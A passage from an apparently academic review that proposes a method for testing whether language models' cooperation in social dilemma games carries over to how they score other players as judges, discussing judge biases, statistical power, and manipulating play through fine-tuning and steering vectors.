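When the dilemmas allowed the same answers, many models chose a side too rarely to reveal a stable ranking, so the correlation fell to near zero or below. The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on the format. In a game, a player must usually cooperate or defect, while a judge can give a middling score. A weak correlation between how a model plays and how it judges could come partly from this difference.

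### Agreement between models that people do not share

A correlation between two measurements can also be too high if both come from language models with similar habits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and collected 2,500 of their replies to ordinary requests. Three of the models also judged the replies, though none rated replies by models from its own developer. The study also had 151 people rate a sample of 300 replies.

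One of the five traits rated was responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user and engaging with the request. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. Correcting for noise in the questionnaire and in people's ratings raised the correlation with people's ratings only to 0.26. The length and formatting of the replies did not explain why the judges agreed more than people did with the models' descriptions of themselves.

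A researcher who had only the questionnaire and the model judges would have concluded that the models described themselves fairly accurately. The evidence for this artefact is limited because it appeared in only one of the five traits, and the difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.042) without correction for multiple tests. Averaged over all five traits, the models' self-descriptions correlated only weakly with ratings by the model judges (0.13) and by people (0.09).

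The warning applies most to how researchers measure play. If they asked models how cooperative they are, or had a language model rate how cooperative a conversation seems, any link they found with judging might reflect a shared idea of what a good assistant sounds like. Counting a player's recorded moves avoids this problem. The judge's scores do not need to match human opinion, because the aim is to find out what the judge rewards.

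Asking a model to predict what it would do is an unreliable substitute for having it play, because models are bad at predicting their own behaviour. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separately asks a model whether reporting someone is morally right, what a person would do, and "Do you report?" The last question asks for a choice in a described situation rather than a prediction, which makes it much like a move in a game written as text.

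*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' statements about how they would behave with what they did. When the question described just the general situation, the correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the question gave details of the specific case, but answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted behaviour just as well (0.28). Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did. A model that describes itself as cooperative may therefore be repeating a common idea of how AI systems behave, which would not help a developer tell one model from another.

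## How a direct test could be run

A search of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no study that measures both how language models play social dilemmas and how the same models score other players when scoring does not reduce the models' own payoffs. The search did not cover PubMed, news sites or the wider web, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

Zhu and colleagues came closest to a direct test, but their assessors had a stake in the game. Li and Shirado's models had to pay to punish, and the onlookers in Liu and colleagues' experiment never played a cooperation game. Hosseini and Khanna asked models to divide goods instead of giving scores.

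*Principled Under Pressure* offers the best template for a direct test. It gave a model each moral scenario in separate conversations, in some as the person who must act and in others as an outsider asked which option is right. It sampled the action 32 times and asked for the judgement in four wordings, because a single answer was unreliable. Rewording the question changed which option the model called right in 30% of scenarios. A test of whether cooperation in games carries over to judging could use the same separation, with games in place of the moral scenarios.

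### Measuring play

Each model would play several social dilemmas, such as one-round and ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, a donation game and a public goods game. They would all face the same scripted opponents, because how often a model cooperates depends on its partner. The prompt would give the rules and payoffs but no goal. It would leave out the name of the game, as Piche and colleagues did, and use neutral option labels that change from trial to trial, as Affonso did.

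Han and colleagues found that multiplying all the payoffs by a constant can change which model cooperates most. Researchers should therefore run each game at several payoff scales and average the cooperation rate over them. They could also split the set of games in half and check whether both halves rank the models similarly. If they don't, the cooperation rate is too unstable to predict how a model judges.

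### Building pairs of matches

The judges would score pairs of trajectories that differ in how much one agent, A, cooperates. A program should generate the moves, so that no judge scores its own play or a related model's.

The two trajectories are hard to match on everything else, because A earns more by defecting if the partner's moves stay the same. A judge that prefers the cooperator may therefore be overlooking A's payoff, and one that prefers the defector may only be rewarding points. The different kinds of pairs below can separate these possibilities. They use the payoffs from the opening example (3, 0, 5 and 1) over 12 rounds, but the partner moves first in each round and A sees the move before responding.

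| What the pair holds fixed | More cooperative trajectory | Less cooperative trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves | Both always cooperate. A gets 36, partner 36 | A always defects, partner always cooperates. A gets 60, partner 0 |
| A's payoff | Both always cooperate. A gets 36, partner 36 | A always defects, partner cooperates 6 times. A gets 36, partner 6 |
| Partner's moves and A's payoff | Partner cooperates 4 times. A defects each time, and cooperates in the other 8 rounds. A gets 20, partner 40 | Partner cooperates 4 times. A cooperates each time, and defects in the other 8 rounds. A gets 20, partner 20 |

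A judge that scores by A's payoff has a negative premium on the first row and a premium of zero on the other two. A judge that scores by the players' total payoff has a positive premium on every row. A judge that rewards refusing to help defectors has a positive premium on the first two rows, but probably not on the third, where the more cooperative A exploits cooperators and gives in to defectors. Researchers should report the premium for each row, since an average would hide these differences.

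The timing of defections also matters. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), a language model judged whether agents in ultimatum games reasoned consistently with their assigned beliefs. It often based its judgment on the agent's final decision, even where the human raters unanimously disagreed. A judge might likewise base its score for a whole match on the last round. When A defects only sometimes, the defections should therefore come early in half the trajectories and late in the other half.

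### What the judge sees

The cooperation premium is a difference between two scores, so a bias that raises or lowers both equally cancels out. A bias distorts the premium when it depends on something that accompanies cooperation, such as friendlier messages.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven judges on answers with the same content but different presentation. The changes included length, tone, a label saying the answer came from GPT-4 or GPT-2, and a note that most earlier reviewers had liked or disliked it. Unfavourable cues lowered scores a lot, and favourable ones had smaller effects. Matches between real agents could contain several of these cues at once, because a cooperative agent may also write longer and warmer messages. The program should therefore print every match in the same format, with the same number of words and no sign of who played.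 If the game includes messages, both trajectories in a pair should contain the same ones.

The descriptions of the moves need to be as neutral as their names, unlike the descriptions Wei and colleagues used. A payoff table would describe the moves without praising either.

The judge should also score each trajectory in a separate conversation, because its score for one half of a pair could influence its score for the other. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a randomly chosen low score for the earlier version. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a further test on one model and task, neither asking for step-by-step reasoning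 nor warning the model to disregard the added information reduced the effect.

Kapetanovic and colleagues made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and randomness setting, but based their margins of error on the 20 texts rather than the calls. A direct test should likewise base its margins of error on the matches, and it needs many different ones. Asking a judge about one match 100 times gives a precise score for that match but little evidence of how the judge would score others.

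The scoring scale can also affect the result. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that listing a five-point scale from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 32% to 46% of the smaller Qwen3-8B's, depending on the dataset. Showing GPT-4o a sample answer worth 5 points changed about 45% of its scores. A test of carry-over should use both orders equally often and leave out scored examples, since the judge would learn from any example how much cooperation is worth.

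Finally, models should use the same answer format in both roles. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models express in short answers and in long ones. In *Principled Under Pressure*, the model reasoned before judging but had to choose an action immediately. Even without an incentive to do wrong, it gave the wrong option an average probability of 0.28 when acting and 0.16 when judging. Researchers could run the whole test twice, once with immediate answers in both roles and once with reasoning in both.

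### Changing the criterion

The judges would score every trajectory under three instructions. Under the first, they would score how well A played, with no definition of good play. Under the second, they would base the score on A's own payoff, and under the third, on both players' total payoff. Only the first instruction can reveal a judge's own leanings, because stating a goal can override a model's default behavior, as Huynh and colleagues found for players.

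The two stated criteria check whether the judge understands the game. A competent judge told to go by A's payoff should score the 60-point defector above the 36-point cooperator and give equal scores to the pairs in which A earns the same. A judge that fails these checks should be left out, because its answers to the open question could be noise, as GPT-3's may have been when Kwon and colleagues gave it no objective.

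### From premiums to carry-over

Suppose five models complete the test and score trajectories from 1 to 10 under the open question. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented model | Cooperation rate | Average score, cooperative | Average score, uncooperative | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10% | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| W | 30% | 6.8 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| X | 50% | 8.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Y | 70% | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
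| Z | 90% | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

The best-fitting line is

premium = 1.0 + 2.0 × cooperation rate

so a model that always cooperates would have a premium two points higher than one that never does. The correlation is 0.80, which looks strong. But if cooperation rates and premiums were unrelated, five models would still give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in ten.

More models would help, though not as much as one might hope. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% significance level, a study of n independent models needs the true correlation to be at least about

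r = tanh[(1.96 + 0.84) / √(n − 3)]

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 25 models, the number Affonso tested, r is about 0.53. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of that size would detect it only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 85 models.

Measurement error makes the correlation even harder to detect. Suppose real differences between models account for 60% of the variation in measured cooperation rates and 80% of the variation in measured premiums. A true correlation of 0.7 would then appear as about 0.49, because measurement error multiplies it by the square root of 0.6 × 0.8.

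These calculations also assume that the models are independent, but models from one developer share much of their training. Anthropic's four frontier models in Affonso's data cooperate between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, so together they add little more information than one would. In the worst case, 25 models from seven developers would count as only seven independent ones, and the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.89 or more.

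Researchers can partly deal with this by subtracting each developer's average from its models' cooperation rates and premiums. The remaining differences show whether a developer's more cooperative models also reward cooperation more. OpenAI's and Google's models would be the most useful, since their cooperation rates vary most.

### Interpreting the correlation

A positive correlation under the open question would support carry-over, especially if it held among models from the same developer as well as between developers. If it appeared only between developers, it might just reflect company-wide training. A correlation only under the stated criteria would suggest that more cooperative models are better or worse at following scoring instructions, which would not be evidence of carry-over.

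A correlation near zero would count against carry-over, provided the models differed reliably in both cooperation rates and premiums. Even then, with 25 independent models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.4, so the study would rule out strong but not weak carry-over. A clearly negative correlation would mean that a developer looking for a judge that rewards cooperation should avoid the models that cooperate most.

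If every judge favoured cooperation equally, the test might have been too easy to reveal differences between them. The stories about good recipients in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* had this problem. The pairs that hold both the partner's moves and A's payoff fixed are harder to judge, like the stories about bad recipients. If the judges agreed on those pairs too, that would be stronger evidence that how a model plays does not carry over to how it judges.

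### Changing how a model plays

A test of the causal claim needs a way to make one model more or less cooperative. The simplest way is to tell it to be generous or selfish, but the result is hard to interpret, because the instruction can affect the scores only if it is present when the model judges, and then the model may just be obeying it.

Further training avoids this problem because it changes the model itself. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, made a selfish and a moral version of GPT-4o, using 400 worked examples of the prisoner's dilemma for each. The selfish version learned to maximise its own expected payoff. The moral version learned to maximise

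U = ½ × own expected payoff + ½ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The selfish and moral versions came from the same original model, but when their partner moved first and cooperated, the selfish version never cooperated in return, while the moral version did so 89% of the time.

Lu and colleagues then asked both versions about self-driving cars that must either sacrifice their passengers or kill more pedestrians. Both endorsed saving more lives, but the selfish version was less willing to buy a car that would do this if family members would be riding in it. Training on the game evidently changed choices that involved a personal stake but not the moral verdict, which is some evidence against causal carry-over. However, the question was not about cooperation, and saving more lives may be so widely approved that training could hardly change the answer. Having the two versions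 score the pairs of matches described above would be a much better test.

Such a test needs a third copy of GPT-4o, trained on a similar amount of material that favours neither move, such as adding up payoffs. Without this copy, a change in the premium could be a side effect of training in general. Lu and colleagues found that their training also made the model much better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules, although none of the examples concerned safety.

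Researchers could also compare models trained with reinforcement learning, such as the defectors, cooperators and reciprocators that Piche and colleagues produced. They should train several copies of each type, because the same method does not always produce the same kind of player.

A third approach alters the model's internal activity while it writes its answer, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B when it was told to be generous and when it was told to be selfish. They used the difference to build a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to that activity or subtracted from it. In a trust game, adding the vector raised the share of money the model sent to its partner from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the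 share to 2.8%. The vector had almost no effect on answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it did not simply make the model write larger numbers.

Zhang and colleagues tested how the vector affected the model's play, not how it affected the model's scoring of other players. A researcher could add the same vector while the model judges matches. The vector might raise everyone's scores, but the premium would grow only if cooperators gained more than defectors. Adding random vectors of the same size would show how much of any change comes from disturbing the model. Xu and colleagues used this control when they steered judges' scores up and down, and the random vectors had about a tenth of the effect of the steering vectors.

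The causal estimate is the change in premium divided by the change in cooperation rate. In the invented example, suppose training raises a model's cooperation rate from 20% to 80% and its premium from 1.2 to 2.4, while the control training changes neither. The effect is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2 points, the same as the slope across the five models, so a causal effect of play on scoring could explain the whole correlation. If the premium stayed at 1.2 even though the model cooperated more, the correlation would more likely come from something the models' training had in common.
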